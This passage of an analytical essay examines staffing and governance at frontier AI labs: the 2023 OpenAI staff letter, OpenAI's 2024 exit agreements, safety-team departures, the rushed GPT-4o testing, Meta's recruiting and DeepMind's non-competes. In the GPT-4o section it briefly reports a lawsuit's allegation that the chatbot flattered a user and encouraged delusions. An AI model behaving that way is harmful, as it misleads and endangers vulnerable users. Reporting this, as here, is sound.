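At the time, many observers took the letter as proof of devotion to Altman. Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk to get Sam Altman*, pointed to signers whose right to stay in the United States depended on their jobs. Hundreds of employees also posted hearts online in support of his return. Some of them surely trusted him, but the risk to visas is weaker evidence of this than it seems. If OpenAI had collapsed, those visas would have been in danger whether or not their holders had signed.

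Murati and Sutskever, who were among the people who knew Altman best, also show that someone could sign the letter without trusting him. Murati's name came first, yet she testified that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. Sutskever signed within days of helping to dismiss him for dishonesty. Both had seen far more of the board's case than most of their colleagues, who may have trusted Altman more, partly because nobody had told them what the directors knew.

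Murati and Sutskever said they supported Altman's return for the company's sake. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and Sutskever that he had signed to try to hold it together. Loyalty to colleagues would lead to the same choice, and there is some evidence of it among less senior staff. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote that "Everyone at @OpenAI is united", and many staff posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". People make public statements during a campaign partly for effect, but these fit the reported reluctance to work at Microsoft, and most signers apparently wanted the previous team restored at OpenAI.

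The staff also had money at stake. When the board acted, OpenAI had nearly completed a tender offer, an organised sale of employees' shares in a private company to investors. The offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its April 2023 valuation, according to HRKatha. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that investors led by Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. If current staff had sold the full $1 billion, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each, though former employees and other investors could also sell.

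By that Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell shares no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price, according to an article from The Information reposted by The Loadstar. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned to OpenAI. One employee doubted that Microsoft would pay staff for the shares they gave up. Anyone hoping to sell therefore had a much stronger reason to want Altman back at OpenAI than to follow him to Microsoft. After he returned, the sale went ahead, and staff got an extra month to take part.

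The share sale probably influenced many signers, but it cannot easily explain all of them. Only 23 of the 770 employees had not signed by Monday night, and a company growing as fast as OpenAI must have had more than 23 recent recruits with little or nothing to sell. Those recruits still had an interest in what their shares would be worth later. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own stake, but he remained a large shareholder, and ABC7 News reports that he valued his holding at about $7 billion in 2026. No published list shows how many shares each signer held, which would be the obvious way to test how much the money mattered.

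Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign. The order of events makes that plausible. Altman and Murati were already texting overnight about when to send the letter to the board, so it had the support of the company's most senior people before most of the signatures arrived. Refusing also became more conspicuous during the day, so pressure explains the last 200 signatures better than the first 200. When 500 people had signed, 270 had not. By evening only 23 were still holding out, and Altman might soon be their chief executive again.

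The evidence best supports the view that employees signed to save the company and keep its people together. The share sale gave many of them a financial reason to want the same thing. Trust in Altman may have been widespread, but the signatures do not measure it, because employees who distrusted him also had plenty of reasons to sign.

### The WilmerHale review and the question of safety

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to the dismissal. They also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The lawyers criticised the directors for acting hastily, without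 a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement accurately stated its reasons. This finding means the directors sincerely believed Altman had not been candid with them, but it did not establish whether they were right. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the committee that summarised it belonged to a board formed as part of Altman's return. Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION*, 2024).

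The summary also says that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That is slightly at odds with the memo, which accused Altman, among other things, of lying to Murati about the deployment safety board, a body that reviewed models before release. The dispute involved the model GPT-4 Turbo, but when lawyers asked Sutskever whether it had gone through that review, or whether Altman had wanted it to, he admitted he did not know. The directors could well have worried about whether Altman told people the truth about safety without believing that any particular product was dangerous.

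The 747 signatures do not show how staff would behave when a deadline cut into testing, because the signers were not deciding whether to skip a test or release a model. A safety researcher might have signed because she thought her work would be worse off at Microsoft, and a colleague who found safety reviews a nuisance might have signed for the share sale. The episode did weaken one possible safeguard, the board's power to dismiss the chief executive. Any later board that wanted to dismiss a popular one, over safety or anything else, would know that the staff might leave with him.

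The new board created an anonymous hotline so that employees and contractors could report concerns without threatening to resign. Murati testified that her problems with Altman continued after he came back. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024.

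## OpenAI, 2024: exit agreements and the loss of safety staff

In one week of May 2024, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, and lost both leaders of its team on long-term risks, Sutskever and Jan Leike. That Friday the news site Vox reported that people leaving the company had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. These contracts make the year's other departures harder to interpret, because a former employee who said nothing might have been content or might have agreed not to criticise the company.

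### The exit papers, clause by clause

OpenAI's staff often received most of their expected pay as equity, in share-like "units" that vested over time. They tended to assume that vested units were theirs for good. In the exit papers of OpenAI (2024), however, the letter confirming an employee's resignation required her to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep her vested units. But the release became void if she did not sign it within seven days.

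In a release of claims, a departing worker gives up the right to sue, often in return for severance pay. OpenAI's version covered discrimination, retaliation and unpaid bonuses, among many other claims, as far as the law allowed. In return, the worker kept the units she had already earned and received nothing more.

Other clauses limited what she could say afterwards. She agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This clause had no end date and also protected the company's officers, employees and investors. She had to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and she was liable if any of them talked. Her units remained at risk after she signed, because OpenAI could take them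 back and recover its legal costs if it established a breach. Disputes went to private arbitration.

An employee who signed the exit agreement could still give information to government agencies, but gave up any money she might recover from a case they brought. This exception was of limited use to a safety researcher, who might be worried about conduct that was dangerous but legal.

According to Whistleblower Network News, Kelsey Piper, who wrote the Vox story, thought a former employee might breach the agreement just by telling a friend that an OpenAI paper was bad. The wording of this release seems narrower, because a private remark to a friend is hardly calculated to harm a company's reputation, but few people would risk their savings on that distinction.

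Vox also obtained emails showing how OpenAI got people to sign. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. OpenAI told another employee, who had asked for two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity". A third refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Shares in a private company are worth little to someone who can never sell them, so this threat was nearly as serious as the first. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

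Most people signed. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, wrote that he had done so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, believing he would lose his shares. OpenAI later said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, even when people did not sign. Both accounts can be true, because the threat of losing equity could make people sign even if OpenAI never carried it out.

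In Hirschman's terms, OpenAI had left exit open but attached a penalty to using voice afterwards. An employee could join a rival but could not safely explain in public why she had left.

### What the leaders knew and what they withdrew

Altman apologised the day after the first report. He said the provision should never have been in any document, and that he "did not know this was happening" but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

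On 22 May Vox published documents that made these statements harder to accept. Kwon had signed the resignation letter with the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held the staff's equity. Those papers included the 60-day rule, allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, and gave it full discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* read the documents as suggesting that Altman did know.

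That goes a little too far. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the relevant passages, because chief executives sign long legal papers that other people have drafted. It is harder to see how Kwon missed the condition, because his letter was short and the condition was in one plain sentence.

Todor Markov, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, later made a stronger accusation in a court declaration. According to Fortune (2025), he called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much Altman knew of the exit agreements. Markov was not a neutral source, since he was working for Anthropic by then and made the declaration in support of Musk's lawsuit.

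Altman's apology gave staff reason to question his ability if they believed it, because it meant he had not known for five years how his company treated departing employees, and his integrity if they did not. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company.

OpenAI retreated within a week of the first report. According to CNBC, it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units or enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms they had signed. The release from non-disparagement terms did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described it as covering "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

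The company was vaguer about share sales. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had "historically" been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. This statement did not rule out excluding critics from a sale.

Outsiders could not easily tell which former employees were now free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from the end of May, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. It found only five who had publicly reported being released from them. The estimate of 500 is a guess based on an incomplete list of former staff. The count of five is a poor measure of how many people OpenAI had released, because former employees with no complaints had little reason to announce their release.

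### Agreements at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had put them in severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June 2024. He added that anyone who had signed one could now say so, "regardless of whether there was a non-disclosure previously preventing it". Given that wording, some of the agreements may have been secret.

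An employee who refused OpenAI's terms risked losing what she had already earned, whereas a worker who turns down severance pay loses only an extra payment. The OpenAI employee therefore had much less freedom to refuse, and the breach of what she thought her employer owed her was more serious. The two kinds of agreement have much the same effect on the public, though. A former Anthropic employee who had accepted money for a secret promise not to criticise the company could not explain her silence.

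Meta went further than either company by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. It secured an order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook who had signed one. The Future of Life Institute (2025) cites Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, who said that Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta responded that she had signed voluntarily. Wynn-Williams did not work on AI safety, but current Meta staff can see from her case how much such a clause can cost.

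### The Superalignment team and its computing power

In 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company said it would commit 20% of its computing power to the work over four years. Researchers in this field run their experiments on large models, so they need computing power as much as salaries. By making the pledge, OpenAI was also telling recruits how seriously it took the problem.

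Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, moving some of its members to other groups. Leike said publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever gave no such reasons and said he was confident that OpenAI would build advanced AI that was "both safe and beneficial".

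How much computing power the team received is in dispute. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a consumer-protection suit against OpenAI and Altman, alleges that the team got only 1% to 2% of the company's total. It quotes a researcher on the team who said most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The state took both claims from an article in The New Yorker, so the complaint adds no independent evidence.

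Even if the figure is right, it can't be compared directly with the 20%, because OpenAI's 2023 pledge was a share of the computing power it had secured by then, and its total has grown quickly since. If it had 1,000 machines when it made the pledge and 4,000 a year later, the promised 20% would be 200 machines, or 5% of the new total, while 1% to 2% of the new total would be only 40 to 80 machines. OpenAI could also argue that it had four years to deliver and that a slow first year broke no promise, but that argument became much weaker when it closed the team with more than three years left.

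Florida's complaint quotes an email in which Leike told the board that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission" and was putting products and revenue first, capabilities second, and safety third. If the quotation is accurate, he objected internally first and left when that didn't work.

OpenAI did not comment on the record when CNBC asked about the team, but pointed to a post in which Altman said he was sad to see Leike go and that the company had more to do. Brockman published a joint statement with Altman saying that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of advanced AI so that the world could better prepare. Neither the post nor the joint statement addressed the computing power.

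### One week to test GPT-4o

The dispute over GPT-4o closely resembles the case of the engineer with three days to finish her test. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google planned to release an updated model that spring, moved its own launch to the day before Google's, and evaluated GPT-4o in one week when the model needed months. The state also alleges that safety staff asked for more time and Altman personally overruled them.

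Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, filed for a man who attempted suicide in 2025 after long conversations with GPT-4o, makes the same allegation about Altman. Both lawsuits quote the same unnamed employee, who said that OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", so they probably draw on the same press coverage and don't independently confirm each other.

Better evidence comes from OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks before each release. Florida alleges that the team later admitted that the process had been "squeezed" and was "not the best way to do it". If the team did say this, the process was compressed, but the remark does not show who ordered that or whether anyone skipped a required test.

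Florida's account does not make it entirely clear which norm OpenAI broke. The written rule it cites, the company's Preparedness Framework, concerned how thoroughly experts and outside auditors should evaluate high-risk systems. The expectation that testing would take several months may have been closer to a professional habit. If so, OpenAI could have complied with its framework even as staff saw that the amount of testing depended on the launch date. Several employees were reportedly "dismayed" to see the new protocol treated as an afterthought.

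The connection the lawsuits draw between the short test and later harm to users is weaker. A longer check for catastrophic risks might not have detected a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or encourage their delusions. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o in November 2024 and January 2025, as Tech Justice Law itself notes, so the model its client used in March 2025 was not quite the one OpenAI had tested in a week.

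A footnote in Florida's complaint suggests that the rushed review led Sutskever and Leike to leave. Leike described a much longer disagreement, and Sutskever praised the company as he left. The GPT-4o launch may have added to Leike's frustration, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

OpenAI's general answer to criticism of its safety work was that it was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Altman has also defended early release on principle, saying in a 2025 talk quoted by Florida that developers learn to build safe systems by deploying them to the world "while the stakes are relatively low". This is a serious argument, since users find faults that no test team would think of. But it works only for faults that are tolerable when they first appear, and tests for catastrophic risks are meant to find faults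 that are not.

### How many safety staff left

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that, over several months, OpenAI had gone from about 30 to about 16 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do most economically valuable work. He didn't think anyone had organised the departures, and described people "individually giving up".

This is one critic's estimate, and it depends on whom he counted as safety staff. But it is plausible, because Goldman's article names 12 people who had left, including Kokotajlo, and the estimate implies 14. SignalFire's data imply that about 18% of staff across OpenAI left each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would have lost about four people in eight months.

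Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone's reasons. His own doubts began before the board crisis of November 2023, which he said "sealed the deal" by removing three directors focused on safety. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI replied that it valued "rigorous debate" about the risks.

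Goldman notes that researchers in the departing staff's field produced some of the best methods for stopping current models from writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons, so these departures could matter even if the sceptics are right about AGI. Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, well-known researchers who considered fears of human extinction overblown and AGI decades away. Researchers with that view would see little harm in the departures, because they would think OpenAI had lost people who were working on a distant or imaginary problem.

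### What selective departures do to a norm

A lab can change a lot without losing many of its staff if the people who care most about a safety norm are the most likely to leave. Suppose a lab employs 100 people, and 30 of them hold the norm strongly enough to object if a manager cut a test short. If half of those 30 and a tenth of the other 70 leave over a year, 78 people remain. Of these, 15 hold the norm strongly, so their share has fallen from 30% to about 19%.

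The lab's attrition rate would be 22%, not far above the rate implied for OpenAI, and that figure would not reveal the change. But if the lab chose five employees at random for a meeting to review a launch, the chance of including at least one committed objector would fall from 84% to 67%.

Ordinary hiring would only partly repair the loss. If the lab replaced all 22 leavers and 30% of the recruits held the norm strongly, the overall share would recover to only about 22%. Returning to 30% would require 15 of the 22 recruits to hold the norm strongly, and a lab that has just lost its best-known safety researchers may struggle to attract that many.

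The example unrealistically assumes that nobody changes their mind. Kokotajlo warned those still at OpenAI that the majority and its incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view at a company. By that reasoning, some of the remaining 15 would gradually come to accept shorter tests. But departures can also embarrass managers into improving a rule. OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement clauses after former employees spoke to reporters and leaked their papers. Years of private grumbling had apparently not achieved this.

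A more optimistic argument is that people who leave can take the norm with them. If the 15 committed people all joined a smaller lab with 50 staff, 15 of whom already held the norm strongly, the share there would rise from 30% to 46%. Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. Others moved into jobs where they could scrutinise the labs from outside. The forum post on exit agreements listed former OpenAI staff in senior positions at the American and British AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models.

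Whether this makes up for the loss depends on which lab poses the greatest risk. A careful lab can set an example by showing that thorough testing is commercially possible, but its staff cannot delay a rival's launch. If the greatest risk comes from the least careful lab near the frontier, the risk increases when that lab's most cautious staff move elsewhere, even though the total number of cautious people stays the same. Former employees who become outside evaluators can criticise the lab, but they usually know less about its unreleased models than they did when they worked there. The exit agreements made this worse, because a former employee could join a government institute while bound by a lifelong promise not to disparage the company she might have to assess.

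### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME reported that eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and that six stayed anonymous. The named signatories included Hilton, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, formerly of the Superalignment team. The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the labs to account. Ordinary whistleblower protection did not help them much because it covers illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

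"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" first asked companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by interfering with their vested pay. OpenAI had largely agreed to this twelve days earlier, though it still made an exception for mutual agreements and had given only a vague answer about share sales. Anthropic was removing such terms from its standard agreements.

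The second request was for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. OpenAI's new board had announced an anonymous hotline in March, but an internal hotline does not by itself reach regulators or outside experts. California's 2025 law on frontier AI required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which also does not provide the independent body the signatories wanted.

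The third was for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. A company cannot create such a culture with a single announcement. A week before the letter, OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members, according to VentureBeat, but a committee of directors does not give ordinary researchers any new freedom to publish. Kokotajlo described a chilling effect nearly three months after the letter, although he had left in April and must have relied partly on friends who were still there.

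The signatories' last and most demanding request was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. OpenAI's concessions in May did not go this far. The company had released people from their promises not to disparage it, but its exit papers also affirmed the separate confidentiality agreement that each employee had signed on joining. A former researcher could now say that she thought a safety test was inadequate, but could still face legal action if she published the results that had convinced her.

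## The hiring contest of 2025 and 2026: pay, vesting and non-compete clauses

In May 2024 OpenAI promised to stop threatening to take away departing employees' shares. A year later Meta was offering some OpenAI researchers very large sums to join it. The hiring contest that followed changed how the labs pay people and how soon recruits own their shares. It produced a good deal of evidence about what makes researchers move, but much less about what happens to a safety norm when the people who uphold it change employers.

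### Meta's offers and the people who took them

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted a new group to work on "superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead the group, according to TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’*. Zuckerberg did much of the other recruiting himself. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, later said on a podcast that Meta had pursued half of his direct reports, and that Zuckerberg had cooked soup and delivered it to researchers himself. Chen admitted that he now delivers soup to recruits too, Fortune (2025) reports.

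OpenAI and Meta disagree about the size of Meta's offers. In Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025), Altman said the signing bonuses were as high as $100 million and the annual pay even larger. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called such statements false and said that people had "misrepresented" the company's pay packages "all over the place". *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* also quotes Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, who told employees that the company was filling "a small number of leadership roles" and that the people hired for them "do command a premium".

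Altman and Bosworth could be describing the same offers, since Altman gave a maximum and Bosworth said few people got anything like it. Meta reportedly agreed to pay Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models, $200 million over several years. The Wall Street Journal reported packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and, in rare cases, up to $1 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Nobody has published the contracts, so it isn't clear how much of this was cash and how much depended on staying at Meta for years.

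Altman said in mid-June that "none of our best people" had accepted Meta's offers. Within weeks, Meta had hired eight OpenAI employees in a fortnight, according to Entrepreneur's *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’*. Ngo (2025), in *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'*, reported that they included Trapit Bansal and three people who had helped to launch OpenAI's Zurich office. The total eventually passed 20, about half a percent of the roughly 4,000 people OpenAI employed by the end of the year. But one of them was Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, whom Meta made its chief AI scientist. Altman's claim is hard to reconcile with that appointment.

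### What OpenAI's leaders told the staff

On 28 June Chen wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", and asked them to "trust that we haven't been sitting idly by". He and Altman were talking "around the clock" to people with offers. The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* reports that OpenAI was also "recalibrating comp", though Chen said there were limits to what he would do to keep people.

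Altman told staff that Meta had gone "quite far down their list" and that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". In the same message, according to Gizmodo, he said that OpenAI was reviewing pay for its whole research organisation. In August the company gave some researchers and engineers one-off bonuses, some worth millions of dollars.

OpenAI's leaders evidently did not think the mission alone would be enough to keep staff. Because the company reviewed pay after some employees had received outside offers, a researcher who had never looked for one could reasonably conclude that she should. Paying only some people creates another problem, because those left out learn roughly how replaceable their managers think they are.

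### The early departures from Meta

Some recruits did not stay at Meta long. Ethan Knight left the core superintelligence team within weeks, and Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal left the wider organisation, as a Meta spokesman confirmed to reporters in late August. The Decoder (2025) cites a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that Zhao threatened to return to OpenAI and signed paperwork to do so before Meta gave him the title of chief scientist. If that is right, money was not enough to keep Meta's most prominent recruit from OpenAI, and the company used status to keep him. Long-serving staff also left, including Chaya Nayak, a product manager who went to OpenAI after almost nine years at Meta, according to Gizmodo.

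Knight and Verma's quick exits are too few to prove that mercenaries do not last, though Altman's supporters could read them that way. If the two were among 20 recruits from OpenAI, and those recruits were leaving at 18% a year, the rate that SignalFire's data imply for OpenAI itself, the chance of losing at least two within two months would be about one in seven. The departures are a little faster than expected, but they could be due to chance.

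### What each kind of payment buys

A signing bonus gives someone a reason to join a lab, but once she has it, it gives her no reason to stay unless she must repay it if she leaves early. Retention bonuses, like those OpenAI paid in August 2025, counter a particular rival's recruiting at a particular time, and a lab may need to pay them again when another rival starts recruiting its staff.

Share grants work over a longer period because employees earn them gradually. At technology companies, an employee usually earns her grant over four years but gets nothing if she leaves during the first year, known as the cliff. In an example from SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, an employee granted 20,000 shares would leave with none after 11 months but 5,000 after 12. OpenAI relies unusually heavily on shares. NDTV Profit puts its average share-based pay at about $1.5 million per employee,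 which for 4,000 people comes to $6 billion a year, nearly half the revenue it expected in 2025.

Staff may owe tax on shares in a private company before they can sell any. Tender offers, like the one at OpenAI in 2023, let them sell shares to raise the cash for it. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, cites an estimate by The Information that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion of shares over five years. OpenAI accounted for at least eight sales and more than $9 billion.

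In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of at most $11 million each. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, so roughly an eighth of the sellers received a third of the money. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years.

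A tender offer both helps and hurts retention. Wilson argues that it relieves the frustration of being rich only on paper, and it also makes the next grant more believable to a recruit. But an engineer with $30 million in the bank can afford to leave. She can also argue with her manager about a safety test with less risk, because being fired would no longer threaten her house. The sale reduces what she would sacrifice by leaving, so the lab must rely more on her wanting to be there.

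### Why a lab would make it cheaper to leave

OpenAI used the standard 12-month vesting cliff until April 2025, when it cut it to six months. It abolished the cliff in December. Musk's xAI had shortened its vesting period for new hires in late summer. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, gives these dates for OpenAI, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) agrees. Both relied on one Wall Street Journal report that cited unnamed people, so they do not independently confirm each other. The report is detailed, though, and names Fidji Simo as the executive who told the staff.

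Take a grant of $4 million over four years. The employee earns a 48th of it, about $83,000, for each month worked. Under a cliff she receives nothing if she leaves before the cliff date and everything earned so far if she leaves after it. With monthly vesting otherwise, and an unchanged share price, she keeps:

| Leaves after | 12-month cliff | 6-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | $0 | $0 | $0.42 million |
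| 11 months | $0 | $0.92 million | $0.92 million |
| 12 months | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| 24 months | $2.00 million | $2.00 million | $2.00 million |

The vesting cliff affects the incentive to stay only in the first year, but its effect is large near the end of that year. After 11 months, an employee who stays one more month gains $1 million under the old rule and $83,000 under the new one.

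In *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, Walker (2025), who works for the share-management software company Carta, reasons that OpenAI must see missing a good recruit as a bigger risk than paying someone who leaves after six months. A simple calculation supports this. If five recruits each left after 11 months, together they would take about $4.6 million that a 12-month cliff would have denied them. That is little more than the cost of one such grant, and far less than Meta was reportedly offering.

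OpenAI's staff also still had unvested shares, which gave them a stronger reason to stay than the cliff had. A recruit who leaves after 11 months forfeits the remaining 37 months of her grant, worth $3.08 million at the original price. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk’s SpaceX* (2025) reports that OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion during 2025. If each share rose in proportion, the part she would forfeit was worth about $5.1 million, more than the whole grant on the day she joined. A rival has to compensate her for that loss or persuade her that its own shares will do better, which becomes easier once OpenAI's share price stops rising.

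At xAI, shortening the vesting period was closer to a remedy for hiring problems. Hiring managers had trouble persuading people even to interview after a run of departures, antisemitic posts by the company's chatbot Grok, and the launch of an animated companion that put some candidates off. According to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI scraps six-month equity cliff for new hires* (2025), people involved in hiring said more candidates accepted offers after the change, though they gave no figures. Their account is still useful evidence that better terms can partly make up for a poor reputation, at least when candidates are deciding whether to sign.

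Simo gave staff a different reason, saying that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before they had received any shares. She probably meant risks in research, but the same reasoning applies to objecting. If the engineer with three days to finish a two-week test is in her eleventh month, a manager who dismisses her for making trouble under a 12-month cliff costs her $1 million that she would have received four weeks later. Without the cliff, she would already own most of it. Abolishing the cliff therefore makes it safer for her to stay and refuse, as well as easier to leave quietly. The labs did it to win recruits, but it may have been one of the few changes in this period that gave new employees more freedom to object.

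### Non-compete clauses at DeepMind

A lab can also try to keep people with a non-compete clause, which bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a stated time. California, where many of the frontier labs are based, voids most such clauses. When Luke Metz moved from OpenAI to Meta in August 2026, an anonymous account that tracks such moves dated his exit to a Friday and his arrival to the next day, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*.

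DeepMind is based in London, and British courts will enforce a non-compete if it is a reasonable way to protect an employer's legitimate interests. Former employees told Business Insider in 2025 that the lab often imposed six-month non-competes on people working on Gemini, Google's main AI model, and year-long ones on senior researchers. TechSpot reports that some spent the time on "garden leave", with full pay and no work. Google called its terms standard market practice, according to heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*.

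Google DeepMind staff had good reason to dislike non-compete clauses that paid them not to work for a year. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, adding, "That's forever in AI." A researcher who spends a year away returns to models she has never worked on. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, publicly criticised the clauses in March 2025. By then he was a vice-president at Microsoft AI, which recruits the same people, so he had a commercial reason to object as well as a personal one.

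There is little sign that the clauses kept people at DeepMind for long. Its two-year retention in SignalFire's data was slightly below that of Anthropic, which could not have imposed most such clauses on its Californian staff. Garden leave may also have inflated DeepMind's figure. In Zeki's later data, three direct rivals hired 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind. Those figures cover DeepMind's staff worldwide, including people not bound by British contracts. The proper test would compare departures from its London and Californian offices, but nobody seems to have published one.

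The clauses probably did delay the transfer of knowledge, which may have been all that Google wanted from them. They may also have discouraged recruits. A candidate choosing between DeepMind and a Californian lab has to consider how hard it would be to leave, and OpenAI was making it easier to leave in the same year. DeepMind's share of European hiring fell steeply over this period, but rivals were also opening offices and offering shares that might soon trade publicly, so the contracts can't be the only cause.

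### What DeepMind's researchers could publish

Scientists often accept less pay than they could get elsewhere if they can publish, because published work builds a reputation they can take to their next job. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made publishing harder. The report cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

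DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers, and its researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One current researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the lab now releasing "the transformer papers", Google's 2017 work that today's language models depend on. DeepMind answered that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field.

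An embargo on commercially valuable techniques is understandable, because a company that gives away its best methods while rivals keep theirs secret will not lead for long. But DeepMind's restrictions went further. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the lab blocked some papers entirely, including comparisons in which Gemini did badly against competitors. The new rules also made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in DeepMind's products. Users and outside researchers need such findings, and a lab that suppresses them teaches its staff that bad results are unwelcome.

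DeepMind's restrictions on publishing could have made it harder for researchers to leave and also made them want to leave more. A researcher with no recent papers is less visible to rivals, so she has fewer alternatives. But if she joined in order to publish, she may feel that the lab has not kept its side of the bargain.

### Founders who left

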